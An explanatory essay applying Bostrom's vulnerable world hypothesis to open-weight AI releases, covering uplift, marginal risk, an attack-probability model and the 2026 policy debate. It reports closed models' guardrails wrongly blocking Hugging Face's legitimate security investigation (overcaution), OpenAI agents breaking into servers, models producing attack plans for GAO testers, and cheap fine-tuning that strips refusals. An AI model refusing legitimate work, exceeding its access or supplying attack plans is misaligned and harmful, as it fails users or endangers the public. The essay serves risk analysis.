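# Open-weight AI and the vulnerable world hypothesis

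## Bostrom's hypothesis and what it means to release a model

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing and governing itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, circulated a draft of the paper in 2018, and the journal *Global Policy* published the final version, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in 2019. He was writing about technology in general, and most of his examples come from nuclear weapons and biology.

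The hypothesis bears on AI because every developer of a capable model has to choose whether to publish the model's weights. These are the numbers that come out of training, and the model's behavior depends on them. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model. If it publishes them, anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it without monitoring. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* compares the open release of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to a bomb that people could build at home. Judging whether the comparison holds for any actual model requires precision about what Bostrom claimed and what a developer gives up when it publishes weights.

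### The urn and the easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he doesn't think anyone's technology policy was careful enough to explain it. People can take balls out of the urn but can't put them back, and this part of the metaphor applies most directly to AI models. Bostrom admits that the metaphor is too simple, since in practice many researchers draw at once and often have some hint of a ball's color beforehand.

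To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

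Szilard's first problem in this "easy nukes" world is that he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he reaches the President, and the government bans nuclear physics. The physicists who lost their jobs guess at the reason, and some guess right. Somebody publishes the secret because he thinks the ban is wrong. Scientists abroad discover it independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere, and the political will to do it would probably arrive only after several cities had been destroyed. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under police raids and networks of informers. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

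Nothing in the story depends on unusually bad leaders or unusually wicked citizens. The disaster follows from how easy the bomb is to make.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities that make the "devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization moves far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition is roughly the world as it is now, and he gives it three features.

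1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where countries see their vital security interests at stake.
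3. People and states have widely varied motives. Many of them act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The apocalyptic residual can matter even if it is tiny. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, many more than there are large cities. The expected number of attacks is roughly the number of people able to carry one out multiplied by the share of them who would want to. A new technology can therefore bring disaster by increasing the number of people who are able, even if the share who would want to stays the same.

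Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is over 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies, and he thought a catastrophe on this scale would be. The harms that people can already trace to open models, such as fake sexual images of real people, are serious but far below this threshold. Someone can therefore think that open models do real damage and still doubt that Bostrom's hypothesis applies to them.

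Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because a vulnerability can close again. In the easy nukes case, it would close if someone found an affordable way to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage.

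### Four types of vulnerability

In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His example is easy nukes. In a Type-2a vulnerability, destruction remains difficult, but powerful actors, usually states, can cause it and have incentives to. His example is a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whichever superpower struck first would survive more or less unscathed.

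Type-2b covers cases in which many people each gain from a slightly damaging act and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which ordinary driving and farming would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. A Type-0 vulnerability comes from a hidden risk, without ill will or bad incentives. For example, physicists might run an experiment that everyone reasonably believes to be safe, and it sets off a reaction that converts the Earth into a strange form of matter.

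Type-1 vulnerabilities matter most for open AI models, because publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone with the hardware to run it, including the apocalyptic residual. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, gives the standard example: if a model had the skills of an expert virologist, its public release could enable rogue actors without expertise to engineer catastrophic biological weapons.

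Bostrom mainly puts AI in Type-2a. He lists it among the technologies that might one day give states strong reasons to attack each other. In a note, he also describes a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more reckless. Open weights could affect such a race by letting every competitor, including states, start closer to the front. This is an inference from his framework, since he doesn't discuss releasing weights.

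Bostrom says that how easy mass destruction must be to count as Type-1 depends on how much damage one success does. He compares two cases that each require a year of work by five semi-skilled people. In "moderately easy nukes", they build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability because the great majority of cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become a much greater threat than it is now. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. This reaches the threshold because one success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological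 weapons.

The second case is especially relevant to AI because it means a model could create a Type-1 vulnerability without enabling just anyone to start a pandemic. It would only have to bring the job within reach of a small, moderately competent team, provided that the resulting agent was deadly enough. The thought experiment can't establish whether such agents exist, or whether a model's advice would make the difference between such a team failing and succeeding, because these are questions about biology and laboratory work.

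Reducing the number of dangerous people also doesn't help very much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the black ball will be. A technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill a million people might, about as plausibly, make it easy to kill ten million, a billion, or everyone. In most of these scenarios, half of the residual would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. The possibilities span roughly four orders of magnitude, and halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Dividing 0.3 by four gives about 7.5 per cent, which is within Bostrom's range.

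Bostrom names four routes by which a vulnerable world could become stable:

- Governments could restrict technological development, which he considers hopeless as a general policy and sensible for some especially perilous lines of work.
- Someone could change human motives so thoroughly that the ordinary spread of them, with its apocalyptic fringe, no longer exists.
- States could establish preventive policing that stops nearly every prohibited act before anyone carries it out, which for a Type-1 vulnerability might take something close to universal surveillance.
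- Countries could build global governance that holds even when their vital security interests pull the other way.

Withholding the weights of a dangerous model would be a narrow use of the first route. Bostrom regards keeping dangerous information from spreading as a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover it, but he thinks buying a little time can be worthwhile.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

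People use "open" loosely when they talk about AI, but the differences in access matter for the risks. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries, describes seven levels of access to a model. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At the second, users can reach it through an app, and at the third, through an API, which lets other software send requests to it. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on their own data. People usually call all four levels "closed" because the weights never leave the developer's control.

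An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the last two steps of the scale, the developer also publishes the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* also requires developers to publish the code behind the weights and information about the training data. When it announced the definition, the Initiative explained that the aim is to let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licences are restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them.

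The difference between open-weight and open-source hardly matters for misuse, since someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and a computer and has little use for a description of the training data. It matters a good deal for science, because researchers studying how a model acquires its biases have to compare them with the biases in the data, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A developer that publishes only the weights therefore takes on most of the misuse risk of full openness but provides only part of the scientific benefit.

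### What changes hands when a developer publishes weights

Many of the protections around a closed model sit outside the model itself. The developer can run filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, monitor for patterns of misuse, find out who its customers are and ban the ones who break the rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go through these one by one and find that none of them reliably survives publication. A developer can ship a filter along with the weights, and a user can simply leave it switched off. Monitoring and bans depend on requests passing through the developer's service, and with published weights they don't have to. (Users can also try to train away the refusals that a developer has built into the model.)

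CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic had found people using its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", had banned and reported the accounts, and had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so the episode serves its commercial interests. But a company can see this kind of use only if the model runs on machines it oversees.

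A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to recall it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it couldn't have forced them to.

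This loss is not quite total. Many people run open-weight models on rented computers, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that specialize in hosting models know which ones they are running and could cooperate with developers on monitoring. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can also take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere or may have kept their own. Closed models can also escape their developer's control if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

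Users gain roughly what the developer gives up. They can run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. They can modify it much more freely than a closed developer would allow, for instance to work in a minority language that has attracted little commercial interest. They also don't have to pay for the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

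They also become independent of the developer's decisions. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them, but a downloaded model remains available and unchanged. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that users can only really own an AI if its weights are open, and that otherwise they borrow it on a company's terms. Those terms can interfere with legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation. According to CBS News, the models' guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

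The analogy with easy nukes is partly right. Real nuclear bombs stayed scarce because fissile material was hard to get. For a capable AI model, the scarce ingredient is the training run, and publishing the weights lets anyone download the result. But the glass-and-battery device in Bostrom's story is itself a weapon, while a model's text can't kill anyone until someone acts on it, often in a laboratory. The danger of releasing a model therefore depends on how much it helps that person.

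### Uplift and marginal risk

Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much using a model increases a person's ability to do a task. It depends on both the person and the model. A model that answers difficult questions in virology may help a virologist little and a chemistry student a great deal, or help neither much if what they lack is laboratory skill. Uplift also has to be measured against what the person could have done without the model, usually with internet access. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results leave uplift possible but don't establish it.

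Uplift is the help a model gives its user. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing the model adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a new one might give a novice a lot of uplift while its release adds almost no marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues did much to establish the idea. They propose that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should work through six steps:

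1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

They then looked at seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard, though they acknowledge that this doesn't make the studies wrong. Their co-authors include employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have a stake in openness, but anyone can check the studies for the missing steps.

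Two examples from Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the test. A language model that recites facts about a pathogen adds no marginal risk if those facts are already on Wikipedia. But people have fine-tuned open image models to produce sexual images of particular individuals, faster and more easily than photo-editing software ever allowed, and on hardware as ordinary as a phone. Kapoor and colleagues find that this marginal risk is considerable and that there is no very good defence against it.

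By the time of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness, while noting that a release might lower a risk as well as raise it. But there is still disagreement about the baseline, so two people could agree on every fact about a release and report different marginal risks. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model slightly better than the best open one. The release adds little risk compared with that open model. The added risk may be substantial if the baseline is instead a closed model of the same ability, because its developer can monitor and ban users, though this depends on how well those controls work in practice.

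Measuring marginal risk has a further weakness if the worry is a black ball. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound. Ten releases that each raise a risk by a tenth would together multiply it by about 2.6, yet each could pass a test that compared it only with the release before. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. A Type-1 vulnerability appears when the last serious obstacle to mass destruction is removed, and a series of marginal assessments could be reassuring right up to the release that removes it.

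## The argument that open models could make the world vulnerable

People who fear a release of that kind don't need to think of an AI model as a weapon. Their argument combines Bostrom's claim about the apocalyptic residual with the loss of control that comes with publishing weights, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A capable enough model can guide people through work that only trained specialists could do before, so more people become able to make a weapon of mass destruction.
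2. If the group of people who are able grows large enough, it will include members of the apocalyptic residual.
3. As long as the model is closed, its developer can notice some of these people and stop them.
4. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do this, and it can't withdraw the weights either.
5. Developers should therefore withhold the weights of models above some level of danger.

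The conclusion applies only to models above some level of danger, so using it requires knowing where that level lies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a developer that requires proof of safety cannot release any capable model, while one that releases models unless they are proven dangerous may discover the danger only after release.

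### Closed services and preventive policing

Filters and account bans let the developer of a closed model do a kind of policing, and Bostrom recommends nearly the same arrangement for biology. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that not just anybody could buy a synthesis machine. Researchers would still get their DNA, and the providers would see what everyone ordered.

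According to Bostrom, whether police can stop an attack in time depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and how easily they can be distinguished from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. Planning a biological attack with a model's help would probably take many conversations, and these would pass through the developer's servers. Telling an attacker from a student is much harder. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies the risks of open models, points out in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a model able to help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone create a harmful pathogen.

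Casper nevertheless thinks that closed developers can do this job well. They can train a model to refuse, monitor its inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about biohazards. He considers this combination quite strong, though not perfect, and says that "there is no known attack" against the best versions. Ordinary practice looks worse. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all closed services, had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks for its investigators, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Those plans were for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid, which are very different from a pandemic. A company might also have banned a real plotter after the model answered, which a test of the answers alone can't show.

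Closed models don't necessarily respond more safely than open ones, either. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist plotter might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open-weight and closed models scored about the same, but every model whose guardrails had been removed failed. The advantage of a closed service is therefore mostly that it has controls around the model and that users can't remove the model's guardrails.

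### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula shows how the parts of the argument fit together:

expected successful attacks a year = people able × share who attempt in a year × chance of success

"Able" here means able to make a serious attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one attempt a year for every million people able to make one, and that 1 per cent of attempts succeed. With 100,000 people able, there would be on average one attempt every ten years and one success every thousand years, so the chance of a successful attack within a decade would be about 1 per cent. With 10 million people able, there would be on average ten attempts a year and one success per decade, but some decades would have two or three successes and others none. If the attacks are independent of each other, the chance of a decade with no successful attack is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at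 least one is about 63 per cent.

| People able | Attempts a year | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the attempt rate in particular may be too high. Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is the share of people in the residual, and most of them presumably wouldn't make an attempt every year.

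Policing adds another factor to the formula, the share of attempts that nobody stops. If a developer stopped nine in ten attempts, and attackers had no other model to use, 10 million capable people would be no more dangerous than 1 million without policing. The ten-year chance would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent. Publishing the weights would end this policing and raise the chance back to 63 per cent.

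The number of "people able" in the formula is different for each kind of attack, and a model can change one of these numbers a great deal without changing the rest. Zhang complains that developers usually don't make clear which attackers they are worried about when they test a model, and proposes that they specify six things beforehand: the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers can't learn much about a funded team with two years from a test result for a lone amateur with a month to spare.

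The formula also assumes that the same share of able people would attack however many are able, which is probably wrong. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill. He writes that AI would raise this person to the level of a virologist with a PhD. Years of scientific training probably filter out most people like this. If so, a model that makes the training unnecessary raises both the number of people able to attack and the share of them who try, so the risk grows faster than in the table. Attacks wouldn't be independent either. Bostrom expects the first one to give people everywhere the idea.

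A model can also make things worse by improving the odds of success for those who could already attempt a catastrophic attack, even if it adds nobody to that group. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how conflicts outside great-power rivalry might affect catastrophic terrorism as AI spreads, and breaks the expected harm into attempt rate, success rate and severity. It expresses more confidence in a rise in the success rate than in a rise in either of the others.

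### Why halving the danger may barely help

In the formula, halving the share who attempt an attack halves the expected number of successful attacks. This is compatible with Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities. The formula covers attacks of a known kind, whereas Bostrom is estimating the chance that civilization is devastated by a technology nobody has seen yet, which might take one attacker or a great many.

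Civilization is devastated if R, the number of people in the residual who have the technology, is at least as large as K, the number of attackers needed. Since nobody knows K, Bostrom suggests a prior that is roughly uniform in log space, so K is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

Suppose K is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to a million, a range of six orders of magnitude. If R is a million, devastation follows in every case. If R falls to 500,000, civilization survives only if K is between 500,000 and a million. That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, of an order of magnitude, so the chance that K lies in it is 0.301 divided by 6, or about 5 per cent. If K instead ranges from one to a thousand, which is three orders of magnitude, halving R from a thousand gives 0.301 divided by 3, or about 10 per cent.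 These are the two ends of Bostrom's estimate.

The calculation assumes that R starts at the top of the range. If R starts far above that, halving it achieves nothing. Similarly, in the illustrative table, halving the number of people able to attack from 100 million leaves the chance of an attack within a decade above 99 per cent.

Keeping dangerous models away from people reduces the number who are able. R is that number multiplied by the share who are willing, so halving either has the same small effect, and Bostrom's reasoning gives no special advantage to restricting technology over changing people. But the number able can realistically change more than the share willing. Nobody knows how to make the apocalyptic residual a hundred times smaller, while the number of people who could carry out a difficult piece of biology might well change by a factor of a hundred or more, if it goes from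 the specialists in a field to everyone who can follow instructions. Reducing R a hundredfold removes two orders of magnitude, which is a third of the risk if the range covers six orders and two thirds if it covers three.

Under the same prior, half measures remove little of the risk. A filter that catches half of all attackers removes 5 to 10 per cent of it, and so does a restriction that keeps a model from half of the people who want it. A closed service would have to stop 99 attackers in 100 to remove between a third and two thirds of the risk. This fits with Bostrom's demand that preventive policing work with "extremely high reliability", and the services in the Government Accountability Office's test don't seem close to meeting that standard.

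Small increases can also compound. A release that doubles the number of people with the capability adds only 5 to 10 per cent, but ten such releases multiply that number by about a thousand, enough to cross an entire range of three orders of magnitude.

The log-uniform prior expresses ignorance, though, and should be replaced when better information is available. If biologists could establish roughly how many attackers a given technology would require, the range would shrink, and halving the number of people able to carry out an attack might matter a lot. The calculation also concerns only the devastation of civilization. For attacks that kill hundreds or thousands, preventing half of them saves about half of the lives, whatever prior one has about black balls.

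### From Bostrom's paper on openness to Amodei's statement

Before the vulnerable world paper, Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society. His main concern was that, in the longer term, openness about code and science could tighten the competition to build advanced AI, so that a developer who took time over safety would lose the race. In the terms he introduced later, this is closer to a Type-2a vulnerability than to Type-1. The argument that open weights could arm the apocalyptic residual uses his concepts, but it was not his main concern in the 2017 paper.

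*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, carefully set out the Type-1 version of the argument. Open models were much weaker then than they are now, but the paper argued that some models likely to arrive in the near future would be too risky to open-source, at least initially. It looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers and auditors access to it. Seger and her colleagues did not oppose open models in general, and they wanted developers to base their decisions on rigorous risk assessments.

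Amodei made his version of the argument in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, responded with a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei explained why in a statement on its website on 27 July.

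He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That risk doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to recall. But he thinks that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce this risk, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to commit such attacks.

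Amodei instead asks for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to them because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it.

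The letter's signatories had claimed that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and uses biology as his example. A capable enough model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with the American program to produce Covid vaccines.

He accepts most of the argument for withholding dangerous weights but leaves its conclusion open until somebody has run the tests. Whether this differs much from a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails. A mandatory test would be pointless without consequences, and the obvious consequence for an open model is that its weights stay private. If no highly capable open model could pass, the policy would effectively ban them, while developers of closed models could add safeguards and retake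 the test.

Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors that threaten the business of closed developers. Amodei denies it. Anthropic would clearly benefit if its open competitors failed the tests Amodei calls for, but it would also have to submit its own models to them, and Amodei opposes a ban on open models, which would have protected the company most directly. Virologists and vaccine makers can assess his claim about biology without knowing his motives.

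### How a first attack might happen

Amodei worries about what models may become able to do. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) starts from an imagined attack and works backward to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that would have led to it. Harvard's Belfer Center published the study in October 2026. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

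Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds they took from laws on advanced AI. If every prediction came true, it would show that a model had helped someone get further than they would have without it, which is the mechanism the Type-1 argument relies on. It wouldn't confirm the vulnerable world hypothesis, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is over 20 million times higher than 50 deaths.

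In Casper's account, an attacker with a closed model has to trick it into giving advice its safeguards would normally block, such as help with a virology experiment. An attacker with an open model has more choices. He can use it unchanged, since open models often have weaker safeguards. He can retrain it to remove its refusals or improve its harmful skills, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Or he can download a copy someone else has already altered. Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

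An attack with a well-guarded closed model would refute this prediction, but the prediction isn't specific to open models. It also covers every badly protected closed model, which leaves out only a few companies' best products. If the first major attack used a badly protected closed model, the prediction would be correct, but the case for withholding weights would be no stronger.

Casper thinks the risk is credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now", though he admits it's hard to point to particular events. He is most confident about cyberattacks, where he expects open models to match the abilities of 2026's leading closed ones by around Christmas. There is less open research on biological and chemical attacks, and no major incident of either kind has occurred. He mentions the Red Four attack in India, in which, he says, people consulted models about harmful substances such as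 ricin. He doesn't establish how much uplift the models provided, meaning what they contributed to the attack beyond what a search engine or a book could have.

The best documented cases of terrorists using AI involve mainstream systems. Antonia Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer study, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. In an article for the national security publication Lawfare, she describes how the group has used major AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. She also notes that the Houthis used Claude Code, a closed product, to write guidance software for a rocket. None of these cases has been catastrophic. They count against the argument in one respect, because they show that armed groups can get help without open weights. A defender of the argument would answer that closed developers can tighten their controls, which would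 give these groups a reason to switch to open models.

### The record of terrorism so far

The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Bostrom on his own blog, doubts that destruction is getting easier. Recent history partly supports him. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government was so worried about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction that it went to war in Iraq. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, terrorists in the following years only experimented with crude weapons that killed few people. Aum Shinrikyo was unusually well resourced, but its 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo killed 14 people.

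Most terrorists don't try to develop new weapons. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks over the past decade, according to a July 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as reported in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Extremists have little money and work under constant pressure, so they prefer methods they know will work. Developing a new weapon takes time and testing, and the police may find or infiltrate the group in the meantime. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* therefore expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

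The lack of successful attacks so far is good evidence that few people have been both able and willing to kill on a huge scale. It's weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people were able. In the illustrative example with 100,000 people able, 99 decades in 100 pass without a successful attack, and someone living through one of them could easily conclude that the danger was imaginary. If 10 million people were able and the same share were willing, there would be an attack in most decades. We would expect to have seen no attacks so far whether or not such an increase is coming.

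Terrorists use simple methods such as guns and vehicles because these are cheap and reliable. If a model made something deadlier just as cheap and reliable, the same preference might lead some of them to use it, though this wouldn't follow for most groups.

A group that wants publicity and recruits has little reason to start a pandemic that would kill its own supporters. The worry applies mainly to individuals and cults that want destruction for its own sake. Bostrom judges it plausible that one in a million people are like this, and the argument would be considerably weaker if the share were much smaller.

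### Materials, leaks and other dangers

A willing person with perfect instructions may still lack ingredients, equipment and practical skill. A model can explain a laboratory technique but can't carry it out. If these are the main obstacles, a better model would enable few additional people, and restricting materials might achieve more than restricting model weights. Bostrom agrees that restricting materials works well against some threats. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his "easy nukes" scenario. Amodei fears that biology will turn out this way, with weapons made from "widely available materials". Trials of biological uplift provide some evidence of how much practical skill a model can replace.

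Bostrom also thinks that a dangerous technology may need specialized equipment and expertise for its first several years. During that time only people in certain laboratories could misuse it, so screening them could meaningfully reduce the risk. A lack of materials or skill may therefore only delay the danger.

The programmer who blogs as antirez raises a different objection in a reply to Amodei. He considers open models the mildest of AI's risks, because developers release them after testing and after similarly capable closed models have been available for some time. The most powerful models are still inside the companies, he argues, and one employee with the wrong goals could leak them as a few terabytes of data. But he also names a virus made by a few individuals as one of his two greatest fears.

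Keeping weights private protects nobody if they leak. But a thief may not share a stolen model, whereas a published one is immediately available to everyone. If the developer's monitoring kept attackers away from a closed model, months without a disaster are also weak evidence about what they could do with the weights.

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that technological societies may become so complex and interdependent that they grow fragile, and that failures could then spread through them without any single destructive invention. Withholding weights would not reduce this danger. It might even make it slightly worse if hospitals, banks and power companies all came to depend on the same few closed services. But Manheim treats fragility as a possible kind of vulnerable world, so his hypothesis adds to Bostrom's list of dangers without removing easily made weapons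 from it.

Whether those weapons are possible depends partly on the laws of physics and biology. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has published notes on the hypothesis, calls a cheap and simple method of causing catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". If those laws permit no such recipe, no model can supply one. If they do, even a closed model might help somebody find it, provided the model was good enough at science. A researcher with honest intentions might discover the recipe through a well-monitored service and publish it before anyone understood what it was. Keeping the model's weights private would not stop the recipe from spreading like any other scientific result.

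## The argument that open release makes the world safer

Supporters of open weights dispute that withholding them is the cautious choice. The most prominent recent statement of their case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July and Anthropic declined to sign. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies had signed that day. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

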